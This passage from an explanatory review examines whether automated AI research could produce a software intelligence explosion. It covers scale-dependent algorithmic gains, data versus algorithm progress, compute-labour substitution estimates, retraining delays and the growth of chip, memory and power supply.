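To explain the gap, they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In both designs, prediction error above an unavoidable minimum falls as a power of training compute, C:

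error = K × C^(−α)

K is a constant, and α measures how quickly a design benefits from more compute. α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^1.39 (1.39 is 0.093/0.067). Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute widens its advantage by a factor of about 2.4 (10^0.39). The advantage was 7.9-fold at a low standard of accuracy and 29-fold at a higher one. By contrast, reversing the four later changes hardly altered α.

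The Transformer is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning it saves a larger share of the compute as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues identified another, the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. It corrected an influential 2020 rule, named after its lead author Jared Kaplan, that had led developers to make their models too large for the amount of text. The correction matters little in small runs and a lot in very large ones.

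Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, about 10^22 operations, gives a 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers, a 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla rule and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else. Together these multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold a year in the historical estimate. Transformers and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

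Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as progress of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, though the current version of the study puts the frontier figure at 2.1. Over ten years, 1.5-fold annual growth compounds to a 58-fold gain, and 2.5-fold growth to more than 9,000-fold.

The extrapolation is the main weakness of this estimate, because the LSTM experiments stopped at around 10^17 operations, five orders of magnitude below the 2023 budgets. Changing the difference between the two α values by 25% can move the estimated total from 3,360-fold to as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold. A cruder version of the same check gives a range from 17-fold to over 2 million-fold. In all these variants, most of the progress came from the two scale-dependent changes.

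Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues looked for changes in how steeply performance improves with compute and found that these changes had a negligible effect. Their evidence came from models that developers had built, and almost nobody trains last decade's designs at this decade's scale. Historical data is therefore poor at detecting scale dependence, so the controlled experiment deserves more weight on this point despite its small size.

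Scale dependence also makes "the rate of algorithmic progress" ambiguous. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that uses more compute every year to train the same design, a mixture-of-experts Transformer, in which only some parts of the network process each word. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but doesn't grow relative to an ordinary Transformer, over which their advantage stays at about twofold.

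### What happens if training compute stops growing

A software intelligence explosion takes place on a fixed stock of chips. A toy rule shows why scale dependence matters there:

C = min(A, T) × T

In the formula C = min(A, T) × T, C is capability, expressed as effective compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. While A is below T, capability is A × T, the ordinary formula for effective compute. Once A passes T, capability is T × T and better algorithms add nothing.

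| Training compute (T) | Algorithmic efficiency (A) | Capability (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 200 | 40,000 |

Between the second and third rows, researchers double A but capability doesn't change, because their training runs are too small for the new methods to help. Then the developer doubles its training compute and capability rises fourfold. An outside analyst would attribute a factor of 2 to the extra chips and the other factor of 2 to that year's algorithmic progress, although researchers had discovered the algorithms earlier. If past progress worked this way, rapid measured algorithmic progress would partly reflect rapid spending on chips, and it would slow when the spending slowed.

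Real algorithms don't stop helping so abruptly at small scale, where the Transformer still beats the LSTM, but a milder version of the rule would still matter. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), though generally optimistic about an intelligence explosion, concedes that algorithmic progress might run at half speed if training compute were held constant. That would halve r, the return to research, and could "very plausibly" prevent an explosion.

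The main reply is that developers found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling. A company that expects several times as much compute next year looks for methods that will work well at that scale. If its compute had been fixed, its researchers would have looked for other methods, and the historical record can't show what they would have found.

J. Tillman makes a related argument in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026). If each level of compute makes a new set of algorithms worth finding, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers could find at today's level, and this could raise or lower the estimate. More compute also makes good ideas easier to recognise. At today's level, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin, so researchers could hardly miss the improvement.

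Ho accepts that large gains at fixed compute are possible but asks why, if they were easy, nobody has found them already. He concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he had thought, but he doesn't rule it out. Capabilities improved considerably in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which counts against a strict limit on gains at fixed compute.

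### A contest at fixed scale

The NanoGPT speedrun shows what researchers can find when they cannot scale up. Since 2024, contestants in this public competition have tried to train a language model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible on eight chips. They must all use the same text and keep the model roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. Each record is fully documented.

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), used AI tools to estimate the compute behind each contest record. The total gain was roughly 30-fold, which he spreads over the seven years since GPT-2 to get about 1.6-fold a year. His team's experiments gave almost exactly the same rate for models of about 10^18 operations, a match he calls suspiciously close. Measuring from the start of the contest instead would give around fivefold a year, but contestants started from a 2019-style model and could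 add techniques that other researchers had developed since.

At 1.6-fold a year, efficiency doubles a little under half as often as at the usual threefold rate, which fits Forethought's guess about progress at fixed compute. But the contest probably overstates progress at small scale, because some winning tricks work only at that size. Gundlach found slightly larger gains for the smaller of the contest's two models, the opposite of what we would expect if gains depended on scale. He also acknowledges that his earlier study covered the historically most important improvements, which favours those that work well at large scale. This supports the reply that the record of past improvements reflects what developers were looking for.

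### Why a burst of progress may end

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI-assisted research to produce "growth spurts". These fade when a component nears its limit, or when a part that AI does not improve holds back the rest. In the toy rule, training compute holds back the rest once A passes T.

The history of GPT-2 shows that gains from running chips more efficiently are nearing their limit. Training the largest version cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and Andrej Karpathy reproduced it for $672 in 2024. Gundlach attributes about a tenfold saving to cheaper hardware and a threefold saving to using fewer operations. This leaves a little over twofold from running the chips more efficiently, though he warns that his inputs could be off by a factor of four. Since then, the speedrun contestants have gained only about 1.1-fold from chip efficiency, while they have continued to reduce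 the number of operations.

A burst can also end because researchers run out of easy gains. In AI research, there may be many improvements that a competent engineer could find in a day but that no company had the staff to look for. Thousands of automated researchers could find them within weeks. After that, adding more researchers of the same ability would add little, and progress would depend on how quickly the systems became able to find harder improvements.

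While AI agents are using up the easy improvements, the temporary speedup looks the same as a lasting acceleration. The speedrun records have recently been falling faster, and either explanation would fit. Researchers can tell them apart by checking whether each extra dollar spent on AI agents keeps buying as much improvement. Tom Cunningham surveyed ways of comparing agents with people as spending rises in a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*. That April, METR had classified the speedrun's improvements by whether people or AI agents contributed them.

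### Better algorithms or better data

The progress left over after accounting for compute also includes improvements in training data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge therefore argued in a 2025 post, circulated as *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, that calling this remainder "algorithmic progress" is misleading. Developers used to train models on largely unfiltered web pages, but now use heavily processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the skills developers want. They also spend billions of dollars on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, has reported revenue of over $1 billion.

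Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed 12-fold, and updating the recipe cut it 3.7-fold.

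If the two savings were independent, together they would reduce compute 44-fold, but upgrading both reduced it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because their effects on test scores roughly add up. Measured in compute, the gains overlap considerably, as the components did in Gundlach's experiments, so the exact split between data and algorithms depends on which upgrade comes first.

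Tillman, like Patel and Han, doubts that data quality matters as much in very large models as in small ones. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can absorb almost anything. Tillman cites a study in which filtering the data helped small training runs but stopped being worthwhile as compute grew. Patel and Han also point out that many improvements to models were valuable because they made enormous training runs possible, a benefit that wouldn't show up in tests of small models.

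Gundlach doubts Millidge's claim for a different reason. Karpathy matched GPT-2 with a third to a tenth of the text, but OpenAI had probably trained GPT-2 on the same pages many times, so part of the saving came from using data more sensibly rather than from better text. Gundlach puts the gain from quality alone at about 2- to 4-fold, and finds Millidge's claim more convincing for specialised benchmarks. The person who posted the claim on the LessWrong forum has also retreated from it, writing in a discussion of Gundlach's study, *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, that the post's title now overclaims. The experiments support Millidge for small models and easy tests, but neither side has a comparable experiment for the largest models.

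If much of the progress has come from data, progress could slow as the gains from filtering run out. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages. Model-written text might extend the supply, but they did not test it. But the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt told them that improving a dataset largely means trying changes and measuring the results, which automated researchers could do well. Training compute would also limit this kind of progress less.

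Forethought's analysis of data bottlenecks identifies two further obstacles that would appear once AI systems do most of the research. First, developers have so far improved data by drawing on human expertise, but models that surpass the best human experts would have to create better examples themselves, which is harder. Second, today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of articles and programs, which would not exist for new techniques. An AI system that reached human level on existing methods might therefore fall below it on methods it had just invented.

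Forethought argues that these obstacles would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. If each generation of improvement would have taken less time than the one before, that remains true when every generation takes 50% longer. This holds only if the proportional delay is the same for every generation. If good data became steadily harder to create as models improved, the delays would grow, and progress could stop accelerating. Forethought supports the assumption of a constant proportional delay by reasoning alone, since no one has yet trained systems far enough beyond human experts to measure it.

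## Can more thinking make up for scarce computing power?

Even researchers with excellent data have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. In machine learning, experts often can't tell in advance whether a change to a model will help. Automated researchers could write the code for an experiment in minutes, but a million of them sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results, in which case their extra thinking would add little.

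One reply is that automated researchers would keep up a fast pace by making the best possible use of every chip. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives the sceptic's answer. He doubts the objection himself but calls it the best one available. The sceptic argues that ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last. Once researchers use their chips as well as they can, nothing offsets the growing difficulty, and progress slows.

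For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, Forethought also asked AI researchers how abundant AI labour would affect the pace of progress. The researchers expected the time needed to run experiments to remain a limit. They guessed that progress might become 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed their uncertainty.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a formula called CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution". For AI research it reads:

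R = [α × E^ρ + (1−α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research effort, the quantity that produces new ideas in the Jones equation. E is experiment compute and L is research labour, whether human or automated. All three equal 1 at today's levels. The weight α (between 0 and 1) reflects how heavily research currently depends on compute, and ρ (rho) measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is 1/(1−ρ).

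If σ is above 1 (ρ is positive), labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If σ is below 1 (ρ is negative), they are complements, and extra labour helps less and less unless compute grows too. If σ is exactly 1 (ρ = 0), the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, E^α × L^(1−α).

Suppose the weights are equal (α = 0.5) and AI multiplies research labour by 1,000 while the chips stay the same. With ρ = −0.2, the labour term is 1,000^(−0.2), or about 0.25. The compute term is still 1, so the bracketed sum is about 0.63. Raising that to the power −5 gives 10.4, so a thousand times the labour produces about ten times the research effort.

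| ρ | σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | 32 times | no limit |

The last column shows a ceiling for every negative ρ. As labour grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and leaves only the compute term, so effort can't rise above α^(1/ρ) times its present level. Doubling the experiment compute doubles the ceiling, but adding automated researchers doesn't raise it.

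The ceiling also depends on the weights of labour and compute. Ho and Whitfill put compute's weight at about two thirds. They base this on OpenAI's 2024 spending of roughly $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, and on a fuller count of research costs, which raises compute's share further. With that weight, a thousand times the labour gives 10 times the effort at ρ = 0 and only about 4 times at ρ = −0.2, where the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6. Ho and Whitfill cut their estimates of r to a third when experiment compute stays fixed because, with this weight and ρ = 0, doubling labour adds only a third of a doubling of effort.

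### How long a burst could last

The simplest model of automated research assumed that effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. If compute is scarce, only labour rises in that proportion, and effort rises more slowly. The percentage by which effort grows when labour grows by 1% is labour's share, which equals (1−α) × L^ρ divided by the whole bracket. Progress accelerates as long as

r × labour's share > 1

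With equal weights, labour's share starts at one half, so r must exceed 2 for any acceleration. If ρ is negative, labour's share falls as automated labour becomes abundant, and the acceleration eventually ends.

If r = 3, which is higher than most published estimates, and ρ = −0.4, progress stops accelerating once efficiency has grown 5.7-fold. That is a little over a year and a half of algorithmic progress at the historical rate of threefold per year. At ρ = −0.2, the acceleration lasts until efficiency has grown 32-fold (about three years of progress), and at ρ = −0.1 until it has grown about 1,000-fold (more than six years). A negative ρ therefore rules out endless acceleration, but a ρ close to zero still allows a very large burst of progress.

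### Estimates borrowed from factories

Epoch AI researchers used ρ = −0.4 to argue that a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold, which fits the 5.7-fold figure above. They acknowledged that they knew of no good estimate for AI research, and instead used the economists Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in American factories. They argued that complementarity is common elsewhere in the economy and should inform expectations about AI too.

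Davidson had heard that other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings of about 2 to 100 times today's pace. He thinks, for several reasons, that these estimates don't apply to AI research.

- In the factory data, the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. A software explosion would raise labour by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the CES formula over such a range.
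- Most estimates measure what happens within a year or so. Over longer periods σ seems to be close to 1, and Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks that fast AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks.
- The estimates describe more workers, and AI systems would also be smarter and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be 6 times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best.
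- Research has several possible routes to better AI. If one needs large experiments, automated researchers can pursue others, such as improving the software around a model or using models to produce better training data.

The argument from reorganisation is weaker than the others, because finding a way to do research with few chips may itself require experiments. The argument from quality is stronger. A brilliant researcher may need fewer experiments to reach the same result, which no number of mediocre researchers could match. The CES formula does not capture this, because it can represent smarter researchers only by counting each one as several ordinary workers, which leaves the ceiling in place.

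Davidson also thinks these ceilings are implausibly low. A ρ of −0.4 implies that trillions of vastly superhuman researchers could make AI software improve only about 6 times faster than today. He thinks they would do much better by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early, designing better tests and optimising every program involved, opportunities that a washing-machine factory mostly lacks. He considers a limit below 10 times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, which leads him to a ρ between −0.2 and 0.

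This is a judgement about what superhuman researchers could do, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic can disagree with it. The interviewed researchers' guess of 2 to 20 times overlaps with the limits Davidson rejects, although they were asked about abundant rather than infinite labour.

### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for AI research itself and worked out how its value affects the long-run prospects of an explosion. If σ is above 1, labour's share of research effort rises towards 1 as automated labour grows, so an explosion needs only r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, the share stays fixed, and r times that share must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, the share falls towards zero, and an explosion is possible only if β is negative. A negative β would also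 allow a fixed human staff to produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu think fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will buy more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. How much more depends on how well compute can replace labour. In the baseline version, the relation is:

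ln(research compute / employees) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

If compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to wages, the company buys about 10 × σ percent more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The price of compute fell sharply over that period, and the companies increased compute per employee so much that its share of their spending rose, as happens when two inputs are good substitutes.

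The baseline version treats an operation on a chip as equally useful to researchers in every year. But as models grow, a test on a small network may reveal less about the models that matter. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. The number of these experiments depends on research compute divided by training compute, and the estimating equation gains a term:

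ln(research compute / employees) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + (1−σ) × ln(training compute)

This reverses the price trend. Each operation became much cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still devoted a growing share of spending to such experiments, as buyers do when they can't easily replace something that has become expensive. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

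Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations in several ways. The standard errors are in brackets.

| Sample or method | σ if researchers need compute | σ if researchers need frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
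| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

None of the estimates of σ in the second column is near 1. Those in the first are less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they call the checks "qualitatively similar", because calculating compute prices differently turns substitutes into mild complements. A σ of 0.89 still allows a great deal of progress, since the ceiling with equal weights would be more than 300 times today's effort.

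### Problems with the spending data

The figures for research compute are the weakest part of the study. Whitfill and Wu relied on one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation, so its close fit to the data (it explains 98% of the variation) is little evidence for it.

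A reader pointed out that the study's data implied OpenAI's research compute was worth about $30 million, but OpenAI had spent around $1 billion on it in 2024. Whitfill replied that an undercount doesn't bias σ if its size is unrelated to wages and compute prices, but he agreed that the discrepancy should make people less confident in the result.

The wage figures come from job advertisements, salary websites, and the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI. Whitfill and Wu assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay. Another reader objected that companies now pay staff largely in shares, whose value has risen enormously, and that the main burden of hiring may be the time it takes to train and manage new people. If so, wages are a poor measure of what it takes to add a researcher.

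Compute prices have a similar problem. Whitfill and Wu used cloud rental rates, although many AI companies buy chips or receive them through investment deals. Renting and owning should cost about the same in a competitive market, but Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips. Companies may also buy chips to serve customers or to prepare for future growth. The reader who raised these points estimated that Anthropic would gain far more from extra researchers than from extra chips at current prices, but it spends more on chips. The method's basic assumption, that companies minimise their research costs, may therefore be wrong.

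Better data also wouldn't fix the study's treatment of labour. Whitfill and Wu treat all workers as identical, so they can't capture the effect of smarter or faster researchers. That effect is one of Davidson's reasons for expecting compute to be a weaker bottleneck than estimates from other industries suggest.

### Whether small experiments are enough

The two versions give different results because they treat experiments differently. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both research inputs and research effort then double, whatever the value of ρ, so an explosion again needs only r > 1. Davidson thinks this undermines the objection, which treats one essential input as fixed. Forethought's 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson, adds that better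 algorithms have in the past reduced the compute needed for both experiments and training runs.

Sceptics answer that developers use efficiency gains to train better models rather than to match existing ones with less compute, and that new ideas have to work on those better models. If an experiment is informative only when it uses at least, say, 1% of the compute of a frontier training run, doubling efficiency leaves the number of useful experiments unchanged.

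Davidson replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He also points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it hasn't. The comparison is imperfect because the number of researchers also grew over the decade, and some of the measured algorithmic progress came from larger scale itself.

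The experiments on how algorithms depend on scale partly support each side. The Transformer beat the older LSTM design even in small runs, so a small test would have identified the better design, though it would have understated its advantage. But researchers limited to small runs might have missed the Chinchilla rule, which makes little difference at that scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) finds that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If that holds for future discoveries, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would mostly find the smaller improvements.

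A company could also stop enlarging its models for a while and use every efficiency gain to run more experiments on models of the same capability. This would relieve the shortage of frontier-scale experiments but delay a more capable system. The company would also have to test whether its improved methods still worked on larger models when it scaled up again.

### Greenblatt's check against history

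The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested the CES formula against the past. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the current wave of AI, the compute available for experiments varied by about eight orders of magnitude, while human labour at the frontier varied by only three or four. If labour and compute were strong complements, such an uneven change should have made one of them nearly worthless.

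When a company buys inputs efficiently, its ratio of compute spending to labour spending changes in proportion to (E/L)^ρ, where E is the quantity of compute and L the quantity of labour. If ρ were −0.4, the 10,000- to 100,000-fold rise in E/L would have cut compute spending 40- to 100-fold relative to wages. But OpenAI spent more on research compute than on salaries in 2024. This is strong evidence against a ρ of −0.4 between labour and raw compute, and Davidson agreed that it made such low values less likely.

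This argument is much weaker against the version with frontier-scale experiments. The number of those experiments has not grown by orders of magnitude and may have fallen, so the decade's data doesn't provide a comparable test. In this version, companies have to spend more on compute just to keep the number of useful experiments constant, and they have spent more.

Greenblatt also makes an argument that covers both versions. He considers a company with OpenAI's chips, but whose researchers think 10 times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's typical one. He thinks this company might progress about 10 times more slowly. In that case, it would be a strange coincidence for the benefits of better and faster researchers to run out at exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff. Davidson replied that a defender of the bottleneck could accept the coincidence, because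 researchers today complain about a lack of compute and the slow company's staff would have more than they could use. Davidson still thinks Greenblatt's argument is probably the strongest one against the bottleneck.

Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. That is about ten years of algorithmic progress at the historical rate of threefold a year. He expects ρ between −0.2 and 0 to matter little until automated labour exceeds the human contribution by several orders of magnitude. But the gap appears earlier than this suggests, since with 1,000 times the labour, effort is already only a third as high at ρ = −0.2 as at ρ = 0.

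### The delay from training runs

Researchers who find a better algorithm through experiments that use little computing power still have to train a new model to get its full benefit. Training a leading model from scratch took about 3 months in early 2025. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the resulting delay in two ways.

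Its theoretical estimate starts from the premise that the pace of progress doubles after roughly five doublings of efficiency, which corresponds to r = 1.2 in the simplest model with β = 1. If researchers also have to retrain the model, the training run must take half as long for the pace to double. One more doubling of efficiency lets them train an equally capable model with half the compute, which takes half the time if they can spread the work over the same chips. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, and the acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would otherwise be enough, retraining raises the number to two.

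The other estimate uses a spreadsheet to simulate an AI system that has just automated AI research after a 100-day training run. Algorithmic progress starts about 10 times faster than today. In one version, half the chips continually retrain the system and half search for better algorithms. In the other, all the chips search for better algorithms, and the system benefits from each one at once, without retraining. The simulation ends when capability reaches infinity.

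| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, 100-day first run | Months with retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion about 3 times as long if training runs initially take 100 days, and 2 to 2.5 times as long if they initially take 30 days. The spreadsheet gives a longer delay than the theory because it starts with full automation and long training runs. If AI takes over research gradually, developers will probably have shortened their training runs before the fastest phase begins, so the delay matters most in forecasts of a sudden jump. On this analysis, an explosion lasting less than 10 months is unlikely unless training times fall first.

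A developer can also improve a system without retraining it from scratch, by running it more efficiently, giving it better tools or doing more post-training. The spreadsheet leaves these gains out, so it may overstate the delay. But it would understate the delay if researchers could not shorten training as planned by spreading it over enough chips.

### Experiments that could measure the bottleneck

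The published estimates of σ come from factories or from four companies' rough accounts, so in 2025 Ho and Whitfill proposed direct experiments. A funder could assign compute budgets to researchers at random and compare how much each group improves its algorithms. If researchers with a tenth of the chips made nearly as much progress, compute would be a weak bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill also proposed testing whether algorithms discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. They admit that a test at the frontier needs as much compute as a frontier training run, which very few organisations can afford. A cheaper but less conclusive approach would be to check whether past improvements came mostly from companies with many chips or from the same few researchers wherever they worked.

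As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published the randomised experiment. The studies of scale by Gundlach's team and of data by Patel and Han cover parts of the other proposals, but at sizes far below the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still cited the 2025 work as the evidence when they discussed experiment compute in September 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an economic model published in October 2026, names experiment compute as a possible bottleneck and leaves it to future research.

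Researchers have begun to test a related idea, that AI systems could choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), five AI agents tried to improve the pretraining of small language models, each dividing a fixed amount of compute between trial runs of different sizes. Only GPT-5.4 did better than under the standard rules, which allow three full-size runs, and it used little of its compute. Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot of its compute and did worse. The agents struggled to choose informative experiments and to judge which results would hold up at larger scale. The test covered only five tasks, and developers have since released stronger models, so the results apply more to the systems of early 2026 than to those forecasters have in mind.

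*TasteVal* (2026) is designed to test this judgement separately from programming skill and to compare AI systems with human experts. An AI system chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent writes and runs the code. The AI system has 40 hours on a single high-end Nvidia chip and 120 hours of real time, so it must decide which ideas are worth testing.

*RSIGym* (2026) comes closest to the experiment with random budgets, but it uses AI agents instead of human researchers. Agents spend a total budget on data, training runs and evaluations. The experimenter can repeat the same task with different budgets, which would show how much an agent's results depend on compute. Testing weaker and stronger agents at each budget would also show how much of a compute shortage better thinking can make up for, at least at the scale of the test.

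## How fast the supply of computing power can grow

If a shortage of computing power for experiments limits what automated researchers can achieve, that limit rises only as fast as companies add chips. Analysts measure the combined capacity of different AI chips in "H100 equivalents". One equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a chip that Nvidia began selling in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025.

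### How quickly chips accumulate

Forecasters often assume that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. That figure comes from Epoch AI, which found that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In a newer analysis, Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means doubling every nine months.

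The slower rate is a better guide to the next few years, because the older average includes an exceptional surge in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia and Google together shipped the equivalent of about 90,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022 and 530,000 a year later. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow at that rate too. Over three years, the stock would grow 36-fold at the older rate and 16-fold at the newer one.

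Growth may have slowed further during the period since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests that it may reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

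Growth in operations per second understates how quickly companies can add automated researchers. Running AI agents also depends on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips. Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Capacity for experiments that consist mainly of training models may not have grown as much. If so, companies can add automated researchers faster than they can add experiments, which makes a shortage of compute for experiments more likely.

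The compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, faster than the chip stock, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). It is unclear whether this has continued since 2024, but developers' spending and the size of their largest data centres give indirect evidence. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

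Leading developers can increase their computing power faster than the world's supply grows only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had about 20% to 30% of the world's installed AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 25% and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, they would need every chip in the world within about three years. Their growth would have to slow to the pace of chip production long before then.

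### Chips, packaging and memory

An AI chip needs three scarce inputs. The first is the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the vast majority of the most advanced ones. The second is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the logic die quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it in quantity. The third is advanced packaging, which places the die and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC also controls nearly all of this capacity.

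Epoch AI compared how much of the world's supply of each component the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025. A second Epoch AI analysis tracked their spending on components from the first quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025.

| Component | Share of world supply used by the four designers, 2025 | Share of their component spending, early 2024 | Share of their component spending, late 2025 |
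|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic dies | about 12% | 13–14% | 13–14% |
| Advanced packaging | over 90% | 19% | 15% |
| High-bandwidth memory | over 90% | 52% | 63% |

AI companies already buy nearly all the packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so they can get more only if manufacturers build more capacity. For logic dies, they can also outbid the makers of phones and computers, until AI uses the entire supply. If AI's use of dies grew 2.5-fold a year and total production stayed the same, that would happen in a little over two years. It should take longer in practice, because manufacturers keep adding capacity and each new generation of chips gets more computing out of the same silicon.

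According to Epoch AI, packaging was the first major bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory is the most likely bottleneck in late 2026, though the evidence is indirect. Memory's share of spending has risen while packaging's has fallen, but newer chips also carry more memory, so the increase may not mean that memory has become scarcer. The evidence for an overall shortage is clearer, as a chip market overview on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page still described demand as exceeding supply in November 2026.

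### Power, sites and local opposition

Chips need a building and electricity to run. The largest AI data centres have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. These trends imply that computing capacity per watt at the largest sites has grown about 1.4-fold a year.

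Slow grid connections and local opposition delay individual sites. Residents may object to a data centre's noise, its water use or its effect on electricity bills. Developers can build elsewhere or generate their own power, so these obstacles slow the growth of global computing power only if they occur in many places at once. The record for site size was still rising in September 2026, which suggests that power was not yet the main limit for the leading companies.

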